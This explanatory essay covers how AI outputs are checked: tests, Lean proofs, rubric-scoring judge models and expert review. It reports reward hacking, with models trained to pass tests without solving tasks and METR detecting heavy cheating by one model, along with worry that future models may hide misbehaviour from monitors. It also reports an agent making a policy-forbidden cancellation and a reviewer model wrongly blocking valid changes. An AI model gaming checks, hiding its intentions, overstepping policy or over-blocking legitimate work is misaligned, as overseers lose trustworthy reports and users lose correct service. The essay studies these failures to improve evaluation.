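The maintainers also looked at a few patches that the tests had rejected, and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI had picked out tasks with repeated failures for its audit, which may explain why its result seems to conflict with this one. METR's 27 tasks were a small, non-random sample, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark.

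METR also expressed the gap in *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. The sevenfold difference is hard to dismiss, even though the estimates are rough because the tasks don't vary much in length.

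### Training a model against its tests

Developers also use tests to train models. In *reinforcement learning* with automatically checked rewards, a model makes many attempts at a task and a program runs the tests on each one. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the behaviour in the rewarded attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can do this millions of times. But the reward depends only on the test result, so training reinforces an attempt that passes without solving the task as strongly as a real solution.

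The numbers in this simplified example are invented. On a set of hard tasks, 5% of a model's honest attempts pass the tests, and all of those are real solutions. At first, 2% of the model's attempts are shortcuts, which can pass the tests without doing the task, and 90% of shortcuts pass. After each round of training, the model's new attempts have the same mix of honest attempts and shortcuts as those that passed in the previous round.

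| | Shortcuts among all attempts | Attempts that pass | Real solutions | False pass rate of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 7% | 4.9% | 2% |
| After one round | 27% | 28% | 3.7% | 25% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 79% | 0.7% | 79% |

The model's score has risen from 7% to 79%, but it now produces almost no real solutions. The tests haven't changed, but their false pass rate has risen from 2% to 79% because training has made most of the model's bad outputs the kind the tests accept. Real training changes a model more gradually, and developers look for this problem. Still, a false pass rate measured before training can be badly wrong afterwards.

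The effect depends on how hard the tasks are. If honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, the share of shortcuts would stay at 2%. Shortcuts come to dominate when honest attempts rarely pass, so the danger is greatest on tasks just beyond the model's ability. Developers can repair the tests, keep some out of training and monitor how the model reaches its answers. The Qwen Team nearly eliminated the shortcuts it was counting, which suggests that such measures can help a lot, at least against shortcuts that developers know to look for. Rewards based on a judge model's rubric scores create the same incentive to take shortcuts.

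A model's shortcuts can make its test results almost impossible to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts:

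| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. METR considers none of the three resulting numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

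All three estimates also assume that METR found all the cheating, since an undetected shortcut counts as a success under every rule. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. It would worry more about a future model that seemed to misbehave much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It therefore approved of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would encourage the model to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR states that this didn't change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects the rate of cheating, so the experiment can't show how much of it came from training.

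### What a proof checker certifies

More tests would soon have exposed the error in `packs_needed`, but a proof can cover every possible order, which no number of tests can do. In the programming language *Lean*, a person or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a program to check them. The program confirms that each step follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results, and that the steps together prove exactly the theorem as stated. The result does not depend on the author's reputation or the clarity of the writing.

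To prove something about a program, someone first has to write its specification as a formal statement. The clinic's main worry is that a patient will run out of pens, so its first attempt might require that for every whole number of doses:

4 × packs ≥ doses

The faulty function meets this specification. For four doses it orders two packs, which hold eight pens, and eight is more than four. Lean would accept a proof that the function never orders too little, and the proof would be valid for every number there is. The function would still order a pack too many whenever the doses fill their packs exactly. To exclude this, the specification needs a second condition:

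4 × packs < doses + 4

For four doses, the faulty function gives 8 < 8, which is false, so nobody can prove that it meets both conditions. The correct formula meets both.

A formal statement can also differ subtly from what its author meant. In ordinary arithmetic, the second condition is equivalent to 4 × (packs − 1) < doses, but this can fail in Lean if the author declares the quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The rewritten condition is then never true for zero doses, and no program can satisfy the specification. Conversely, if a specification assumes something impossible, every program satisfies it. For example, any function provably gives the right answer for every order of fewer than zero doses, because no such orders exist.

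AI systems can write the program, the specification and the proof. Nobody has to trust the proof's author, because the checker verifies the proof, but somebody still has to compare the specification with what the clinic wants. If one agent writes all three, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in each, just as the misread rent appeared in both the ledger and the bank statement. If the manufacturer later switches to packs of two pens, the orders will be wrong even though the proof is still valid.

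### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems or groups of related results, produced largely by an unreleased model. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that many, but not all, of the proofs came with a *formalisation*, a version written in Lean. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

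OpenAI had been more careful with a smaller release in August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs and described how its staff had helped to formalise them. By contrast, it presented the October manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a formalisation might contain errors.

A day after releasing a collection of AI-generated mathematics papers, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, claims or citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems,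 while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. A wrong sign in a crucial step is the kind of error that the proof checker Lean catches, because the next step no longer follows.

Mathematicians had not read all 722 manuscripts closely, so the three withdrawals do not establish a very low error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He thought seven were notable, and only one of those had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or fixable. But more than half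 of the proofs have not been formalised, and he expects some of these to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Mistakes can also spread between manuscripts. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and that nobody had confirmed either result at the time of their writing. If either is wrong, the proof fails, even if it contains no other errors.

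One of the most important claims, made in a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function, is also among the better supported. The function's *zeros* (the inputs where it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues report that the result has a Lean proof and that someone has replicated the check outside OpenAI's repository. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's shared mathematical library. A sceptical mathematician can therefore compare those nine lines and the standard definition with the claim, and rely on Lean to check the proof instead of working through all 199 pages.

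Few of the results have this much support. Leech and colleagues reported that four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. International Business Times reported that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release hadn't endorsed the findings. At the end of November, Infobae still reported that about 42% of the main results had been formalised. Apart from the withdrawn papers and a few others with serious errors, most of the release still seems to be neither confirmed nor rejected.

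A Lean proof can also differ from the paper published with it. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the problem is solved, but Lean has checked only the proof in the code, not the one in the paper.

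In October OpenAI announced a later result, a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. This time it asked five outside physicists to assess the proof before releasing it. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked whether the Lean formalisation corresponded to the problem, and declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. The formalisation runs to about a million lines, and the physicists didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Relying on Lean to check the proof is reasonable if the physicists read the formal statement and every definition behind it correctly, but a misreading would undermine the result however thoroughly Lean had checked the proof.

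The checker is a program and could have a bug. Anthropic reduced this risk for its proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions a computer can calculate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof passed three checkers that different developers wrote independently. But all three checked the same formal statement, so their agreement doesn't show that the statement represents the conjecture correctly.

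## Judge models that score against a rubric

Comparing a formal statement with the conjecture it represents requires understanding what both mean, and so does comparing the clinic's letter with the patient's chart. "She took methotrexate for three months without relief" and "MTX stopped wk 5, nausea" have almost no words in common, so it is hard to write a fixed program that detects the conflict. A language model can often detect it, and with a rubric the model can produce a list of verdicts that people can score and audit.

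### From requirements to a score

Experts first write the requirements and give each one a number of points. The judge then receives the output and one requirement, and returns "met" or "not met". It does this separately for every requirement. Finally, a program adds up the points:

score = points for every item marked "met" / sum of all positive points

A rubric can also list faults, which carry negative points. For a fault, "met" means that the output contains it. Here is an invented rubric for the clinic's letter, scored once with the correct verdicts and once by a judge that overlooks the note about nausea:

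| Item | Points | Correct verdict | Judge overlooks the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the diagnosis | +4 | Met | Met |
| Describes earlier treatment as the chart records it | +8 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the new drug suits this patient | +6 | Met | Met |
| States the dose and schedule | +2 | Met | Met |
| Fault: makes a claim that the chart contradicts | −10 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 2 / 20 = 0.10 | 20 / 20 = 1.00 |

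One overlooked note raises the score from 0.10 to 1.00. The score also depends on which items are in the rubric. Without the last row, the correct verdicts would give the letter 12 points out of 20, or 0.60, because a good explanation and a correct dose partly make up for a false statement. That may be acceptable when comparing two models, but a clinic deciding whether to send a letter will want to make some requirements mandatory.

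Mandatory requirements produce more false alarms. Suppose a letter has 12 of them, and the judge wrongly rejects each one 5% of the time, independently of the others. A flawless letter then passes all 12 only 54% of the time. The clinic can keep the mandatory list short, or use a program to check the requirements that don't need a judge. PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks for agents that work with electronic health records, combines program checks of the record with a rubric-based assessment. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a run must pass both to succeed.

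### HealthBench and its judge

The best-known medical rubrics belong to HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, some synthetic and some written by people trying to make models fail. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different requirements, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The requirements cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and whether the answer follows instructions. GPT-4.1 is the judge. A model's overall score is its average over all conversations, or 0 if that average is negative.

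OpenAI tested the judge on 34 requirements that apply to many conversations, for which it had 60,896 verdicts from physicians. It measured agreement with *macro-F1*. For each of the two possible verdicts, one calculates:

F1 = 2 × agreements on that verdict / (2 × agreements on that verdict + all disagreements)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one. The clinic's judge from the first example agreed with the expert on 855 good letters and 80 bad ones, and disagreed on 65. Its F1 is 0.96 for accepting and 0.71 for rejecting, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.84.

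GPT-4.1 got a macro-F1 of 0.709 when its verdicts were compared with physicians'. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707, so the figure is reproducible. But it isn't very high. If physicians had marked half the requirements as met, and the judge had made as many false positives as false negatives, a score of 0.709 would mean that 29% of its verdicts differed from a physician's.

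OpenAI's defence is that physicians disagree with each other about as often as judge models disagree with physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This kind of claim goes back to MT-Bench, a 2023 set of chat questions, and it seems fair here. In Hisada, Orimo and colleagues' *JHealthBench-L* (2026), pairs of Japanese physicians independently decided whether answers met 911 requirements and agreed on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51.

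But matching a second physician is a low bar if physicians agree only three quarters of the time. It may be good enough for a benchmark, where random errors largely cancel out over thousands of verdicts, but a clinic deciding about one letter can't average out an error in a single verdict.

The test also covered only the general requirements. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 requirements it applied were specific to one conversation. These specific requirements may be easier to judge because they tend to name the exact fact an answer should contain, but OpenAI's figure doesn't show that they are.

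### Who writes the requirements, and for whom

A judge can apply a requirement correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the requirement doesn't suit the case. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, replacing foreign emergency numbers, guidelines and drugs. In a case about cough syrup, the Japanese product has different ingredients, so even with the product's name translated, the original rubric would have penalised an accurate description of it.

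Hisada and colleagues then compared the adapted rubrics with a plain machine translation. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the requirements they had modified, compared with 7.3% from re-grading alone. The ranking of 18 models stayed broadly the same, so a ranking can be stable even when many verdicts about individual answers are wrong.

Expert time is the main expense in writing rubrics, so developers would like models to write them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which judges were about 27% more accurate with requirements written by experts than with ones written by models. The Japanese team got better results with GPT-5.5. Its specialists adopted the model's proposals for 80.7% of the requirements and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch, probably because GPT-5.5 started from rubrics in which physicians had already decided what mattered.

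The wording of the criteria also matters. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on assessment in which raters given vague criteria interpreted them differently or fell back on a general impression. A clinic would do better to ask whether the letter gives the start and end dates of each earlier drug than to ask whether it describes the patient's history adequately.

### A successor for clinicians

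In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which uses questions from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI selected its 525 cases from 15,079 real conversations. The benchmark adjusts scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to mention items on the rubric.

OpenAI claims that GPT-5.4 beats physicians on the new benchmark even when the physicians have unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The best score OpenAI published was 0.590. *MDIA* warns of a possible conflict of interest when a benchmark's provider also sells models, and argues that such scores can't replace clinical trials or studies of real outcomes. That seems right, because a high score is evidence that an answer contains what physicians thought it should, but doesn't show that patients do better.

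### Other ways to ask for a verdict

A judge can give the whole answer a single mark, say from 1 to 5, instead of checking requirements one at a time. This takes little computation, but the clinic can't tell from a 3 what to fix, and raters may disagree about what a 3 means. In a test on questions about diabetes, obesity and heart disease, *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* found that raters agreed more when they answered precise yes-or-no questions than when they used such scales, and took about half the time.

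A judge model can also compare two answers and pick the better one. This pairwise comparison suits a developer choosing between two versions of a model. It is less useful to a clinic checking letters, because the better of two letters may still contain a false statement. It also introduces *position bias*, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual precaution is to run the comparison again with the order switched and record a tie if the preference changes.

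When someone has already written a correct answer, the judge can compare the output with it. This takes less knowledge of the subject than grading without one, but the judge may reject a valid answer that takes a different approach. A correct answer is rarely available in deployment.

All these judges can use only the material they are given. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that gather evidence before deciding. Such a judge might rerun a program, read a file or check a dose against current prescribing information. In the clinic, it could open the chart and request the pharmacy's record. The extra steps take time and money, and the benefits so far are uneven. The survey compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found gains on some but not others. The benchmarks mostly measure whether a judge's verdicts match people's preferences, so they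 may understate the value of finding a missing fact.

### Judging long outputs

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built a benchmark called RuVerBench to test judge models on agents' work, which is often long. It has 2,458 cases, each with one output, one requirement and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. Some outputs are research reports, which average about 7,000 tokens, and the rest are complete records of coding agents at work, which average about 49,000. Two groups labelled every case independently, agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and then settled their differences. The labelling took about 500 hours.

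Peng and colleagues scored 18 models on *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of met requirements that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet requirements that it marks as unmet. In the terms used for the clinic, this is 1 minus the average of the false pass rate and the false alarm rate, and guessing gives 50%.

| | Best judge | Average human labeller | Weakest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
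| Research reports | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 94.5% | 51.6% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Coding records | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) | 90.5% | 61.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) |

The best judge models were about as accurate as one careful person. However, the requirements were easier than many real ones, because Peng and colleagues had removed those that were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information.

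Judges made two main kinds of mistake. Sometimes they accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. In one case, an agent was supposed to keep its hidden instructions private. It correctly refused to reveal a password-like key but quoted the hidden rule as its reason, and the judge passed the agent based on the refusal. At other times, judges added conditions that the requirement didn't contain, such as a particular wording.

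Checking several requirements in one call to the judge saves money. Doing so made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding records every model tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten percentage points. Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, though it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

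Telling a judge model to be strict had no consistent effect. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A prompt that works for one judge may therefore make another less accurate, so a team that changes its judge model has to test the prompt again.

### When the judge reads the conversation and misses the act

A judge model that gives the same verdict twice may still be wrong, and *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives a good example. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and can change the company's database. In one case, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy didn't allow her to cancel, and the agent cancelled it anyway. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it.

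Im recorded 2,160 such conversations and scored each in several ways. The benchmark's *native scoring* compares the final database with the correct one. A GPT-4.1-mini judge read the conversation and the agent's tool calls without access to the correct answer, as a judge in a deployed service would. Im also wrote a *commit-boundary check*, a rule that compares whether the request should have changed the database with whether the database changed.

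The judge gave the same verdict twice in 98.2% of conversations, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2%. To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 conversations by hand. Weighted to represent the full set, their labels imply that the agent handled about 43% of the requests wrongly. The error rates below follow from his figures for whether the agent handled the request correctly:

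| Check | False pass rate | False alarm rate | Bad share among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 92% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol judge | 30% | 23% | 23% |
| Commit-boundary check | 50% | 3% | 28% |
| Native scoring | 16% | 20% | 13% |

The small judge barely reduced the share of bad conversations, from about 43% before it checked them to 42% among those it passed. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol helped a good deal, but the study found no significant difference in accuracy between it and the commit-boundary check, which doesn't use a model.

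The sample included 11 conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change. The small judge approved all 11 in the main experiment, and 10 when Im gave it the full text of conversations he had shortened. GPT-5.6 Sol approved six. The commit-boundary check caught all 11. But it doesn't establish whether a permitted change was the right one, and somebody has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

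Giving the judge the company's policy, a natural remedy, barely affected the small judge. It made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right as failures.

Eleven cases is a small number, and the second labeller worked at the same organisation as Im. The two also agreed only weakly on whether the agent had complied with the policy, with a kappa of 0.31. The gap between the small judge and the other checks is large enough to hold despite these weaknesses, but the exact percentages may not be reliable.

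Im also tried having a model review each change before the agent made it. This didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and in the shop it sometimes blocked valid ones. In one conversation, the reviewing model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the record, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. Checking exactly what a judge received can show whether a bad verdict came from the judge or from its input.

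### Length, style and local knowledge

In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) tested judge models where local knowledge matters. Community health workers in Rwanda had submitted questions about patients, and both language models and clinicians had answered them. Six other clinicians and five judge models rated about 3,000 of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. The researchers counted a judge model as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

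The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was equivalent on two and usually too harsh, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was equivalent on one and usually too lenient. Combining the judges with carefully chosen weights gave equivalence on five criteria, compared with one when the weights were equal.

These results look much worse than OpenAI's, in which GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 requirements. Williams and colleagues point out that HealthBench criteria check whether an answer contains a specific thing, while their own criteria were general and used a five-point scale. Their prompt to the judges was also simple and left out Rwandan guidelines, which might have helped. A judge can do well with a general rubric in some settings. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a judge used one to score summaries of patient records and agreed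 strongly with human raters. The source records were available in that study, and local custom probably mattered less.

The Rwandan study also measured two common biases, one of which is a preference for longer answers. For each standard step up in length, the odds of a higher rating rose by a factor of 1.2 for clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. Longer answers may be better, so the clinicians' factor is a more useful baseline than 1, which would mean length had no effect. The judge models detected missing information more reliably than padding, which may be one reason they rate longer answers higher.

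Judge models can also favour answers from their own model family. When an answer came from a related model, the odds of a higher rating were 1.7 times as great with Gemini as the judge and 1.2 times as great with GPT-5. MedGemma, also a judge, rated answers from related models slightly lower. The clinicians had the strongest preference, with odds 2.7 times as great for answers written by other clinicians. Part of that preference could be due to better answers rather than bias.

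Despite these faults, judge models are much cheaper than clinicians. A clinician's assessment cost $9.17, about 75 times as much as one by the most expensive judge on answers in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, an earlier study using Rwandan data, considered a scenario in which each of the country's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day. Human checking would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that rate. By the same arithmetic, the most expensive judge would cost about $1.7 million. However, four of the five judges matched the clinicians less closely in Kinyarwanda than in English.

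### Blind spots that judges share

In Rwanda, every judge model failed on one criterion, bias against particular groups of people. The clinicians thought that some answers might be biased, but nearly every judge gave nearly every answer a perfect score, so adding a second judge would not have helped.

The clinic's judge accepted 855 good letters and 20 bad ones, so about 2.3% of the accepted letters were bad. The clinic could add a second judge with the same error rates and send only the letters that both accept. If the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, it accepts 4 of the 20 bad letters (20%) and 812 of the 855 good ones (95%), and the bad share falls to 0.5%. If it makes exactly the same errors, all 20 bad letters pass again and the share stays at 2.3%, although the clinic pays for twice as many model calls. If it accepts half of the 20 bad letters, the share is about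 1.2%.

More generally, write *c* for the chance that the second judge accepts a bad output that the first has already accepted. With *b* for the share of bad outputs and *f* for the first judge's false pass rate:

share of all outputs that are bad and pass both judges = *b* × *f* × *c*

If the judges' errors are independent, *c* equals the second judge's false pass rate. Shared training data, or training on each other's outputs, could raise *c*.

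RuVerBench contains some evidence on how independent current judges are. The mistakes of three strong judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding records, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. But if overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with similar accuracy would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. On that reading, the three judges make mostly different mistakes but still share mistakes several times as often as they would by chance. Wrong human labels may explain some of the excess, because every judge that gets a mislabeled case right is marked wrong.

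The Rwandan figures also suggest that judge models apply a common standard for good answers that differs from the clinicians' standard. Average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of judge models and 0.32 between pairs of clinicians. If the judges differed from clinicians only in being more consistent, agreement between a judge and a clinician should fall between those two values, but it was lower than both, at 0.22.

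The judge can also make the same error as the agent whose work it checks. If both wrongly treat five weeks as an adequate trial of methotrexate, the agent will write that the patient has completed one and the judge will mark the statement correct. Shared errors may have contributed to the trouble in the tau2-bench experiment, where the main judge was the same model as one of the agents, although Im's study wasn't designed to separate that cause from others.

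Using a judge from another company should reduce the overlap, but probably not to zero. A second check of a different kind may work better than another judge. The pharmacy's record doesn't depend on any model being right about methotrexate, and on tau2-bench a rule that uses no model caught the forbidden changes that judges had missed.

### Does a judge's confidence reveal its errors?

If judges were less confident when they were wrong, the clinic could send only the doubtful letters to a person. The obvious measure of confidence is the probability that the judge model assigned to "yes" or "no" in its verdict. Many providers don't disclose these probabilities, which are often uninformative anyway. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) found in *VERDI* that when GPT-4.1-mini returned its verdicts in JSON on public benchmarks, the probability was above 0.999 at least 99% of the time, whether or not the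 verdict was right.

A standard measure for this is *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On three public benchmarks, GPT-4.1-mini's probabilities scored 0.37, 0.52 and 0.51. Three smaller Qwen models scored between 0.32 and 0.49, which means their wrong verdicts tended to have higher confidence than their correct ones.

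VERDI instead looks for signs of error in the judge's written reasoning. It has the judge split the output into separate claims and check each one against the source. A program then measures how many of the steps support the final verdict, how one-sided the results for individual claims are, and whether the passages the judge quotes appear in the source. If the clinic's judge wrote "the chart records that she stopped after five weeks" and then concluded "supported", the first measure would drop. A small statistical model, fitted to verdicts whose correctness is known, combines these measures with simpler ones such as the number of hedging words.

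On the same benchmarks, VERDI scored 0.72, 0.74 and 0.91. Qi and colleagues, who work for the job site Indeed, also tried it on the company's own system, which checks AI-written statements against job advertisements and résumés. On three of the system's rubrics, VERDI flagged 18% to 23% of the verdicts for human review, and these contained 71% to 88% of the judge's errors. On one of these rubrics, which covers job details, the judge's accuracy was 83.7% overall and 97.1% among the verdicts that VERDI didn't flag.

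That would save a lot of reviewing, but a clinic should expect somewhat less. The reported results use the cut-off that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, and a clinic has to choose its cut-off before it knows which verdicts are right. How well the method works also depends on the kind of requirement. It did well where the judge compared facts with a source, but in the test with GPT-4.1-mini its AUROC for spotting exaggerated promises was 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The plain probabilities also worked better on Indeed's data than on the public benchmarks, and did better than VERDI on two rubrics, including the one for exaggerated promises.

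VERDI works because a judge that makes a mistake often contradicts itself in its reasoning. But Zhou and colleagues found that strong models tend to build a coherent argument on an early mistake, which leaves little for VERDI to detect. VERDI is also unlikely to flag problems the judge can't detect, such as bias in an answer, because nothing would prompt the judge to hedge. A clinic therefore needs an expert to read some of the answers that the judge confidently passes, and the expert's labels can also help the clinic correct for the judge's error rate.

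### Training on rubric scores

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in training, because a rubric can grade work that tests can't check. As with tests, training reinforces whatever passes, which can include padding or a confident false claim. A model can also manipulate the judge into passing an output that doesn't meet the requirement.

*Cura 1T* (2026) reports a case in which the average score rose while some answers got worse. Its developers started with the model Kimi K2.6, which lost points on HealthBench mainly by leaving out things the rubrics asked for and seldom by committing the faults they listed. They trained it on examples that included the kinds of things it had left out. Its score rose from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional and from 0.222 to 0.332 on a set of hard HealthBench cases. But the score on the cases that got worse fell by 0.252 in the first set and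 0.508 in the second, and the developers discarded that round of training.

They then removed boilerplate copied from medical-chart templates from the training examples, wrote cleaner ones and trained for less time. The scores rose further, to 0.634 and 0.372. Boilerplate was a predictable problem, because a template that mentions everything will often satisfy a rubric that rewards mentioning things. The later scores are better evidence of progress than the first ones, but they still come from a judge with a rubric. Physicians would have to compare the answers, without knowing which model wrote them, to show how much of the gain they would recognise.

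## Review by experts

A rubric contains only what its writers thought of before they saw the case. Suppose the clinic's letter meets every item on its rubric, including a recent negative tuberculosis test. The test is required because the new drug suppresses part of the immune system and can reactivate the disease. The patient tested negative in January, but a rheumatologist reading her chart notices a remark from March that her father, who lives with her, has tuberculosis. The rheumatologist wants to repeat the test before the patient starts the drug.

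The clinic could add an item about recent exposure, and good rubrics grow this way, but the next letter will probably have a different gap. Experts notice such gaps because they know what a complete case looks like, and nobody has written down all of that knowledge. They also weigh considerations against each other, which fixed points for each item can't capture. If the patient's joints were deteriorating fast, even a few weeks' delay could do lasting harm, so the rheumatologist might choose a different drug instead of waiting.

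### Putting the question to the experts

"Is this letter good?" is a poor question because reviewers will interpret it differently. In an opinion piece for Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam imagines a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. The two may disagree only about what they were supposed to judge. The clinic should therefore write its question down, such as "Given this chart, would you sign this letter as it stands, and if not, what would you change?"

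At least two experts then answer without knowing each other's verdicts. If possible, they shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the letter, since reviewers may favour their peers' work over a model's, as the clinicians in Rwanda perhaps did. Mixing in some letters written by staff helps to hide who wrote each one and lets the clinic compare the agent with its staff. On the points that matter most, the experts should commit to an answer before they see the system's, for instance by listing the patient's earlier treatments from the chart before they open the letter.

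The clinic should measure agreement at this stage, because discussion would make the verdicts look more alike than they were. Only then should somebody settle the differences, a step called *adjudication*. A majority vote is the easy way to do it, but it works badly when the main worry is a fault that most reviewers miss. Suppose each expert misses 30% of bad letters and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent:

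| Rule | False pass rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Reject if any of three objects | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Under majority rule, the other experts outvote the one rheumatologist who noticed the remark about the father. Letting any expert stop a letter catches far more errors but raises many false alarms. An adjudicator can then check the page behind each objection and dismiss most of the false alarms while keeping the valid objections. Real experts miss some of the same errors, so the actual false pass rate would be higher than 2.7%.

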